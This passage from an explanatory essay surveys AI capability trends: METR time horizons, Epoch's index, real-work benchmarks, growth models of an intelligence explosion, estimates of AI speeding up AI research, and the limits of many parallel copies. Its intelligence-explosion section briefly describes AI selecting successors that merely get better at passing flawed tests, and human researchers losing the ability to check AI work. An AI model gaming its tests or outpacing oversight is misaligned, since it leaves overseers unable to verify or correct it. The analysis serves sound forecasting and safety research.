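The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

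However, equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. The increase from GPT-4 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet spans the whole 2-to-30-minute range, which could make progress in 2024 look more dramatic than it was. But beyond that range, the time horizons of the later models in the table kept doubling at almost the same rate, about every four months. If those later doublings were harder, AI was improving faster in 2025 than in 2024.

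Models then began to exceed what the test could reliably measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update METR published in November 2026, used longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker where a task needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

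Time horizons can show a jump in ability but not a gap in understanding, because they rate tasks by how long people need to finish them. A task that no person could ever finish can't be placed on that scale. Even at the top of the 2026 scale, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

### The speed-up that came with reasoning models

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It works rather like an IQ test, giving more credit for results on harder tests. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

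In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared eight possible curves by how well each predicted later models from earlier ones. Progress sped up on three of four measures, including the index and METR's horizon. The best description was one straight line for older models and another for reasoning models, which appeared in 2024 and write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The second line started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

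This is the best evidence so far of a jump in the general ability of language models. Developers began to use more computing power for each answer and more reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, over the same few months, so the jump didn't come from a single discovery. It may also be narrower than it looks, because the three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reward the right ones automatically. The fourth measure, which allows a model five attempts at a programming problem and no outside tools, showed no speed-up, although there were few older results for comparison.

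In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) doubts that anyone can tell a big step from a small one, because no scale of AI ability has units that, like a thermometer's degrees, always represent the same amount. He also suggests that Epoch's index and METR's horizon could share a flaw that made both seem to speed up in 2024, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that progress sped up. This is a good objection to precise claims about growth rates, but it matters less for a specific task, where people can see that a system can now do something it couldn't do last year.

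It is unclear whether growth in the index has sped up again since then. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, the highest at the time, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The leading score rose 20 points in the 14 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, then 16 points in roughly the next 14 months, so the leading models alone show no second acceleration. But METR estimated, using Anthropic's own version of the index, that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

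### Freelance projects and easy questions

Tests with automatic grading leave out most of what people do for a living, so Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

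Steady improvement could have produced this apparent jump. A client either accepts a project or doesn't, so an agent can get much better while almost all its work is still unacceptable, and then, within a year, do acceptable work on a large share of projects. Whether the improvement was steady or sudden may not matter much to the freelancers whose work it can now do.

Epoch tried something similar with its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best models met about two thirds of the requirements. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index.

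Technology companies see the same gap between tests and work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compares METR-style estimates with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimated task lengths for comparable models were 33 times as long as those AI could handle at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. He attributes the gap to real work being much messier than a test. The gap undermines forecasts that simply extend METR's curve, but it doesn't show that AI has stopped improving at messy work. By his figures, the tasks AI could handle at OpenAI grew longer between June and October, though much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

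Models also still fail at things people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question. This is about what we would expect if errors add up as they do in long tasks, since a system that is right 97% of the time gets five independent questions all right 86% of the time.

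Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it probably exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use. The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the score. A model can help prove a famous theorem and still misread a picture that a child would find easy. Kelly and colleagues attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, and found that extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

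### What it means to cross human level

Computers passed the best humans at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016, and had roughly caught up with the best forecasters by mid-2026. In late 2026 they were still behind the best humans at designing tests for AI. Computers therefore reach human level at different times on different tasks, and METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

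The unevenness persists among tasks of similar length. METR's first set of estimates gave GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore mostly reflects differences between tasks rather than chance variation between attempts at the same task.

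So AGI has no obvious starting date. If it means matching a typical human at most cognitive tasks, the date depends on how we list and weight the tasks. AI will be far ahead of humans at some tasks by the time it catches up on its weakest, so the first system that everyone accepts as AGI would probably already exceed human experts in mathematics and programming, and would work much faster.

Chimpanzees and humans have uneven abilities too. The chimpanzees in Herrmann's experiment beat the children at using a stick, but that doesn't make the two species about equal. A weakness matters if it prevents one side from using its strengths. For example, a brilliant programmer who forgets every conversation overnight could still do excellent work for a day, but could hardly run a company.

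### The missing piece

Smooth progress so far doesn't rule out a jump later. Suppose a job requires five abilities in succession, and an AI is 99% reliable at four of them but only 5% reliable at the fifth. It completes the job about 5% of the time. If developers raise the fifth ability to 99%, it completes the job about 95% of the time. The average of its five abilities, which is closer to what a capability index measures, rises only from 80% to 99%.

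Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *If Anyone Builds It* that AI could lag behind human ancestors in long-term memory or continuous learning, and that something might "click" once developers fix that. They add that there could be a dozen candidates for the missing ability, which makes the idea plausible but very hard to test.

Continual learning is one candidate. A model's parameters normally stop changing when training ends. The model can use the text it is given, but it won't retain a skill it works out during one task for the next unless someone saves notes or trains it again. A new employee, by contrast, may be slow for a month and very good after a year. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported a test of this using a complicated board game, and the results suggested that AI struggles to learn from its own attempts. If a model could keep what it learned, and every copy could share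 it, AI might gain an advantage like the one culture gave human ancestors.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects a bigger change. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that the human brain uses a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm that nobody has yet discovered. Language models get most of their ability by imitating what people have written. People invented language, farming and science with nobody to imitate, so he thinks their brains must be doing something else. He expects language models to stall before they can do the same work.

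Byrnes argues for a jump by contrasting language models with a learner that has to work everything out for itself. A language model is useful early because it can repeat human knowledge that it could not have discovered. The other kind of learner would seem unimpressive until it could master difficult subjects on its own, and by then it would have nearly everything it needed to surpass people. Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research.

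Culture weakens Byrnes's example. No single brain invented science, and people with modern brains lived without farming for most of their history, so the brain's algorithm, whatever it is, achieved little until knowledge had accumulated. Byrnes could answer that a new AI could read everything people have already learned and think much faster. But then its advantage would come from the algorithm, existing knowledge and speed together, and the algorithm alone might not be enough.

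The mathematical results of 2026 also show that language models can go well beyond repeating what people know. These results don't refute him, because computers can check proofs, which lets developers train models on mathematics by trial and reward. His claim is more about fields where nobody can supply the reward, and METR and Epoch still find AI weakest in those fields.

The main argument against a missing piece is that progress has rarely depended on one. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year for a decade, and perhaps sixfold recently. They attribute most of this to many small changes, and less to a few breakthroughs such as the transformer design behind today's language models. About 37 improvements of 3% each would compound to a threefold gain.

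That evidence is about doing known things more efficiently, whereas adding a missing piece would let AI do new things. Reasoning models are a closer precedent. They brought a visible jump in ability and faster progress, but they came from several changes at once and didn't make AI better than people at everything. Memory could well follow the same course. Developers already let models keep notes and read them back, so the weakness may shrink a little with each release, and abilities would then improve faster without a sudden jump.

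Byrnes's algorithm would give much less warning. If he is right, its early versions would do badly on every test that language models now pass, and METR and Epoch would have little reason to measure them.

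## AI that improves AI: when a feedback loop would speed itself up

AI now writes most of the code at the companies that develop it, so it may help to find any important ability it still lacks. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that machines that design better machines could leave people far behind. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

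His argument gives a reason to expect improvement to continue, but not to expect it to speed up. If each machine is only slightly better than the last, and the next improvement is much harder to find, progress could become very slow. Economists have a model of research that distinguishes between progress speeding up and slowing down, so recursive improvement is the most precisely modelled way a divide could open.

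### What decides whether progress speeds up

Let *A* be the level of AI software, such as how much useful work it gets out of a given computer, and let *L* be the amount of research effort. In suitable units, the growth rate of *A* is

*g* = *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The first exponent, λ, measures how much extra research effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress 52% faster. The second, β, measures how quickly research gets harder. If β is 0.5, progress at the same effort slows by 29% each time the software doubles.

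If a company doubles its research staff once and then stops hiring, its rate of progress jumps by 52%, then falls as the easy ideas run out. With these numbers, progress returns to its old rate after the software has doubled 1.2 times. That number is λ ÷ β, or *r*, the number of software doublings that one doubling of research effort produces.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed number of computers. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes

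*g* = *A*^(λ−β)

If *r* is above 1, each doubling of software pays for more than the next doubling, and growth accelerates. If *r* is below 1, growth fades. The value 1 is a threshold, like the critical value of *k* in a reactor. With λ at 0.6, a modest change in β puts the loop on one side or the other:

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Change in growth rate per doubling of software | +7% | −10% |
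| Growth rate after ten doublings, compared with the start | 2.0 times | 0.35 times |

In the first case each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 15 times the length of the first. That can't happen, because *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Genewein and colleagues say that such growth usually bends into an S-curve long before it becomes infinite, but that nobody knows when this would happen to AI research.

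The table also shows that acceleration can be gradual. With *r* at 1.2, software must become about a thousand times better before progress is twice as fast. How quickly progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio.

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, give a much faster example. They set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, averages from an analysis of past AI research, and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, and after about 17 months progress is more than ten times faster than today.

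However, a λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, which is hard to believe if researchers get in each other's way. With the same *r* but a λ of 0.6, a tenfold speed-up would take about three years, which is still very fast but would give governments twice as long to react.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* from periods when the number of researchers grew but the rate of progress was fairly steady. If the rate stayed the same, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty, so *r* equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that each year AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient and staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms of these figures (0.92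 ÷ 0.86) gives an *r* of 1.07.

Others have applied similar methods to different fields. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson also made an estimate with Thomas Houlden, and Ege Erdil and colleagues made one from the history of chess programs. Ho and Whitfill published two more in Epoch AI's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

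| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought (Eth and Davidson) | Several | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

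Most of the central values are above 1, but only one range lies entirely above it. The ranges also leave out some of the uncertainty. Ho and Whitfill, for example, measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in a field, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose work contributed.

A bigger problem is that computing power was growing quickly during this period. Some inventions, including the transformer, help large models much more than small ones, so progress that looks like better software may have depended on bigger computers. One of the studies that Tadepalli uses accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes that depend on scale. If only the factor of 2.6 counted, *r* would be about 0.1. This is surely too pessimistic, because companies already have large computers and would keep benefiting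 from them. But the estimate of *r* depends heavily on what researchers count as software progress.

Efficiency alone is also not enough. If AI can't do some essential research tasks, people have to do them, and cheaper AI labor for the other tasks soon stops helping. Tadepalli therefore added a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. He estimated the rate from METR's time horizons and ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. The efficiency condition held in 56% of them, the task condition in 85%, and both in 49%.

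He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The simulations are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on one poorly measured number, the rate at which AI gets cheaper to run at a given level of performance. The loop never sustained itself in the fifth of simulations where that rate was slowest, but it did in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

### Whether a shortage of computing power would stop it

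AI researchers have to test their ideas on computers. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more computers than before, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run tests.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates it for labor and computing power in AI research, using two models. In the main model, labor could readily replace computing power, so the feedback loop could accelerate. In the other, which accounts for experiments growing along with the largest models, the elasticity was about zero, so the loop probably could not accelerate.

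Intermediate elasticities can also stop the loop. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an argument from Epoch AI that uses an elasticity of 0.7, the figure for labor and capital in American manufacturing. Under the standard formula, if labor and computing power start with equal weight, unlimited labor would raise research output less than sixfold. Ho and Whitfill used a formula that is more favorable to the loop and gives computing power twice the weight of labor. It still cuts the effective *r* to a third of its value, which puts it below 1.

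One objection to the manufacturing formula is that it implies AI research should have almost stopped in 2012, when computers were far smaller, yet AI was advancing quickly. Defenders of the formula can reply that the best models of 2012 were small too, so researchers could test ideas at full size. The dispute therefore depends on whether experiments have to grow with the models. Scaling laws let researchers predict some results for large models from small ones, but other ideas work only at large scale. More efficient software may not help much, because it makes the largest models more advanced as fast as it reduces the computing power that experiments need.

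Companies could settle much of this by experiment. For instance, they could randomly assign some research teams much less computing power than others and compare what the teams discover. Ho and Whitfill propose a test of this kind.

### Harder ideas, slow tests and work that nobody can grade

Research has become harder in many fields. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. This doesn't imply that *r* is below 1, though people often cite it as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Chip density doubled about 21 times over that period and research effort doubled about four times, so *r* for chips was about five. Chip progress didn't speed itself up, because people did the research and their numbers grew slowly.

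In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly that anyone who predicts such extraordinary growth needs very good evidence that it would last. He thinks lasting growth is unlikely because new ideas become harder to find and because of bottlenecks and physical limits. He also points out that in areas such as chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance.

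His argument is persuasive against growth that accelerates indefinitely. It is weaker against a limited burst, since nine doublings are enough for a tenfold speed-up in Chan and colleagues' example. The evidence from chess also depends on the scale, because a steady rise in Elo rating is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Nobody knows whether Elo rating or the odds of winning is a better guide to how well an AI can do research.

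Software research has few of the physical delays that slow medicine, and MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to speed up computer science more than drug development. But training a large model can take three months or more. If every generation needed a run that long, there could be no more than four generations a year, however fast the AIs doing the research could think. Companies could partly avoid this limit by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, though it is unclear how much it would improve.

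Grading may be a more serious obstacle. A computer can time a program or check a proof, but it is much harder to tell whether a line of research is worth five years of effort. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. Anthropic asked its models what they would have done, and another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Since Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than the company's researchers. And if Claude's judgment did surpass theirs, they would find it harder to tell whether the answers had been judged correctly.

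If AI selects its successors by a flawed test, successive generations could get better at passing the test while their research improves more slowly or not at all. A faster loop would produce more of these poor selections before anyone noticed.

### How much AI research AI does in 2026

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own software, up from a few percent in early 2025. Engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says that increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason may be that writing code is only part of an engineer's job. If it takes half of their time, an AI that did it instantly would only double what they get done.

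Claude is strongest when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI and asks it to make that code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

In a more open-ended test, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it would have after training on correct answers. Two people reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size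 models.

The companies' surveys of their own staff are less convincing. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that Claude let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. In METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they thought it had made them faster. That trial used the tools of early 2025, so it doesn't show how useful AI is now, but it does show that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

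The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought that other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

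Outsiders can't check that 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers. According to a summary by Globaia, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life".

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Better models come from better software and from more computing power for training. Growth in computing power did not speed up, so software progress must have accelerated more than overall progress, to perhaps two to three times its earlier pace. Software progress depends on both experiments and labor. If the two matter equally, labor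 must have grown by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings the estimate to roughly tenfold. If the acceleration compounds, the simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The uncertainty compounds with each step of the calculation, which also assumes that Anthropic did not greatly increase the computing power it uses for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks it probably did, because faster researchers would have made more experiments worthwhile. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45. In this model, doubling progress takes either about 3.5 times as much labor or twice as much of both labor and computing power. On his figures, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.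 METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, which is separate from the computing power used for experiments.

A doubling in the pace of progress also doesn't necessarily mean that AI is recursively improving itself. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates a 90% speed-up with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, when AI was not yet doing much of the research.

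METR's result also doesn't show that *r* is above 1. A company's progress can speed up a lot as AI takes over one task after another, then slow down once AI has taken over all it can. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains are not yet large enough to sustain an acceleration without more people or computers, but are probably getting close. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

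### A large lead or a difference in kind

Suppose two companies enter the loop six months apart. If software doubled steadily every 4.5 months, the leader's software would always be 2.5 times as good as the follower's. When *r* is above 1, the lead grows. In Chan and colleagues' example, the leader completes nine doublings in 17 months. The follower has completed only about three by then, so the leader's software is about fifty times as good. If nothing stops the follower, it reaches the same level six months later, so this is not a qualitative divide, although the leader could do a great deal with its advantage in those six months.

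People trying to understand the research would face a similar problem. If AI produced a year's worth of discoveries every five weeks, a scientist who needed a year to learn them would fall another 47 weeks behind with each batch. She would never catch up, and she would become unable to check what the AI was doing, even if she could understand any of it given enough time.

The growth model can't settle whether anything would be beyond her, because it describes AI software with a single number. When *A* doubles, that may mean the same AI at half the cost, or a more capable AI at the same cost. Chan and colleagues admit nobody knows how to trade one off against the other. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. But students can become experts, so time may close this gap. In Tadepalli's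 own model, an AI that outthinks every human researcher counts merely as a more efficient one.

If the loop only made language models cheaper and faster, it would give their owners many more AI workers rather than a new kind of mind. A chimpanzee that thought a thousand times faster would presumably still not learn physics. A divide in understanding would require the loop to produce an AI that can understand things humans can't, which assumes such an AI is possible.

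Faster research would help find a new kind of design, if one exists. A discovery that would take people 30 years might take three at ten times the pace. But a loop that keeps whatever scores best on today's tests could miss a new design that does badly at first, as Byrnes expects his undiscovered learning algorithm to do. Someone would have to see its promise and persist, and AI still seems to lack that kind of judgment.

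Anthropic considers the possibility that scaling up current models will never produce this judgment, and that a new idea as significant as the transformer would be needed. People would then have to discover the new design, because AI might not be able to find it without already having it. The company thinks such a stall is unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving, and most progress comes from the kind of small steps Claude already handles well.

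Researchers could test whether the loop had produced a model that differed in kind from earlier ones by giving an older model far more time and computing power. If the older model caught up, the two would differ only in degree. If it still fell short with a thousand times the resources, the new design would have crossed some threshold that earlier AI had not. Researchers would need a separate test to find out whether people were also below that threshold.

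## Many fast copies: a large difference made only of quantity

Giving an older model a thousand times the resources would show how much more it could do through quantity alone. AI only as clever as a skilled person could also gain from quantity because, unlike a person, it could be sped up and copied. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of such systems, each running far faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence, even if none exceeded human level individually. How much useful work they would do, and whether that work would give them power over people, are separate questions.

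### Six advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that AI has over brains and that grow with computing power. Most already exist, at least in part.

| Advantage | In late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Exists: a language model can read several books in seconds |
| Thinking speed | Partly exists: models finish many tasks sooner than people, but long tasks still take hours |
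| Working memory | Partly exists: a model can work with two or three novels' worth of text at once, but may use it poorly |
| Moving between machines | Exists for whole models: anyone with a suitable computer can run a downloaded one |
| Exact copying | Exists, including copies of everything a model has read and written during a task |
| Pooling of experience | Partly exists: copies share notes, but seldom what they learn from practice |

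People cannot copy themselves exactly. In *RoboTeam* (Fan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), AI agents controlled up to 16 simulated robot arms using only camera images. A lead agent could create helpers that started with its full history of the job. A human manager has to brief each new assistant and leaves most things out.

Methods for pooling experience are less developed. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained one model on the combined results of up to nine copies working together, so every copy benefited from what any of them had tried. After training, however, the copies can usually share only what they write down. Genewein and colleagues also mention the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, compact ideas because they can communicate so little at a time. If he is right, AI systems that can send each other everything may never need to form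 such ideas.

### What 100,000 fast copies could get done

Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of an AI for a year, each as able as a skilled worker and 50 times as fast. Together they do 5 million worker-years of work. For comparison, UNESCO counted about nine million full-time researchers in the world in 2018. Genewein and colleagues' test of superintelligence involves tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. If there were 30,000 experts, the copies would match their total work in 22 days.

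That total assumes that the work divides perfectly. If only a share *F* of a job can be split and the rest has to happen in order, no number of workers can speed it up by more than 1 ÷ (1 − *F*). This limit is Amdahl's law, which *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) applies to AI agents. The table shows how much faster each of two groups could finish a job than one person could, if coordinating took no time. Each group does 5 million worker-years of work in a year.

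| Share of the job that can be split | 5 million people | 100,000 copies at 50 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 times | 500 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 5,000 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | About 50,000 times |

On a single job that is 99% divisible, the copies therefore do only a thousandth of the work in the headline figure. The company could avoid most of this loss by spreading them over many jobs. With 100 copies on each of 1,000 such jobs, they would do about 2.5 million worker-years of work.

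The copies keep their fiftyfold lead in every row because speed also shortens the steps that have to happen in order. Speed is harder for humanity to match than numbers, because it can put more people on a problem but can't make them think 50 times faster.

Speed helps less when the work has to wait for something else. If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting for patients to recover or concrete to set, workers 50 times as fast finish the project only about 8.5 times as fast. Checking causes delays too. *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (2026) estimated that parallel agents would repair a program with 32 parts 3.69 times as fast as one agent if checks took no time, but only 2.42 times as fast if they took a minute. With eight parts and five-minute checks, one agent would be faster.

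Faster thinking would considerably speed up even some physical work before the machinery became the main limit. Fan and colleagues' agents spent 58% of their time thinking and 37% using robot arms, so instant thinking would have made them roughly 2.4 times as fast.

Extra time also helps only if a system keeps making progress. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, let agents work on a machine-learning problem for six or twelve hours. The average score was 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Splitting the same total hours between two agents working together raised the average by 5.4 points. An AI that runs 50 times as fast as a person does not gain 50 years' experience in a year if it stops improving after an afternoon's work.

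### Copies with the same blind spots

A hundred people who estimate something independently can average out their mistakes. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging helps much less. If the errors of any two members of a group have a correlation of ρ, a group of *N* is worth this many independent estimates:

*N* ÷ (1 + ρ(*N* − 1))

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.906 between repeated answers from the same small model to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. At that correlation, 30 answers are worth 1.10 independent ones, and 100,000 answers are still worth only 1.10. Using different models would help only a little. Their errors had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 of them are worth 1.65 independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found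 a similar problem in forecasting, where ten copies of a model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters and were no more accurate than one model alone.

Copies of a model fail together partly because some questions are hard for everyone. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), which tested copies of models on the card game Hanabi, attributes most of their shared failures to this shared difficulty. Human experts would presumably get many of the same questions wrong.

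Because the copies think alike, adding more of them improves judgment less than it increases the amount of work done. A company can have 100,000 copies write 100,000 different programs, and their similarity doesn't matter unless they all introduce the same security flaw. But if the company asks all of them whether a plan is wise, it gets little more than one opinion.

### Measured returns to more agents

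Teams of agents sometimes do worse than one agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving teams and single agents the same total computing budget. Teams did 57% to 81% better at financial analysis, where one agent could study the news while others read company filings. They did 39% to 70% worse in a planning game in which each step depended on the last. In that game, one agent looked up a recipe that was instantly available, another checked an inventory that everyone could see, and only the third did necessary work. Across all six kinds of task, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

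These were models from 2025 in small teams. Wang and colleagues tried up to 100 agents on tasks where a computer could score every attempt. Keeping the best of many independent attempts soon stops helping, because if scores follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the best of *N* attempts is about

μ + σ√(2 ln *N*)

By this formula, increasing the number of copies a thousandfold, from 100 to 100,000, raises the best score from 3.0 to 4.8 standard deviations above average, a smaller gain than the first 100 copies produced.

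Putting all the agents in one large team didn't solve the problem. Scores fell on all four tasks when a team grew from 64 agents to 100. Ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%, since agents could share discoveries within each team and the researchers could choose among ten results. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) likewise found that adding agents to teams that built web software made the teams more efficient at first, then less so.

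Running more copies can sometimes compensate for a weaker model. Wang and colleagues found that, at equal cost, teams of a small model beat the much more advanced GPT-5.6-sol on four of eight tasks. On one formal mathematics task, eight teams scored 52.0 and five GPT-5.6-sol agents scored 47.9. This required a reliable way to pick out the best answer, which much real work lacks.

Often, extra agents mainly save time. In Zarov and colleagues' experiments, a trained organization of nine copies scored 39.0% on difficult proof problems, compared with 23.8% for one copy. But over all their tests, a single agent allowed to write as much as the whole organization got about four fifths of the benefit, though it took about three times as long. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, one agent completed about as many tasks as a hierarchy of agents. With the largest sets of arms, the typical task took the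 single agent 22 hours and the hierarchy 5.5 hours.

Today's results may understate what copies could do if developers trained them to work together. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models, which had not been trained for teamwork, into the same organization, each did worse than it had alone on 12 of 16 tests.

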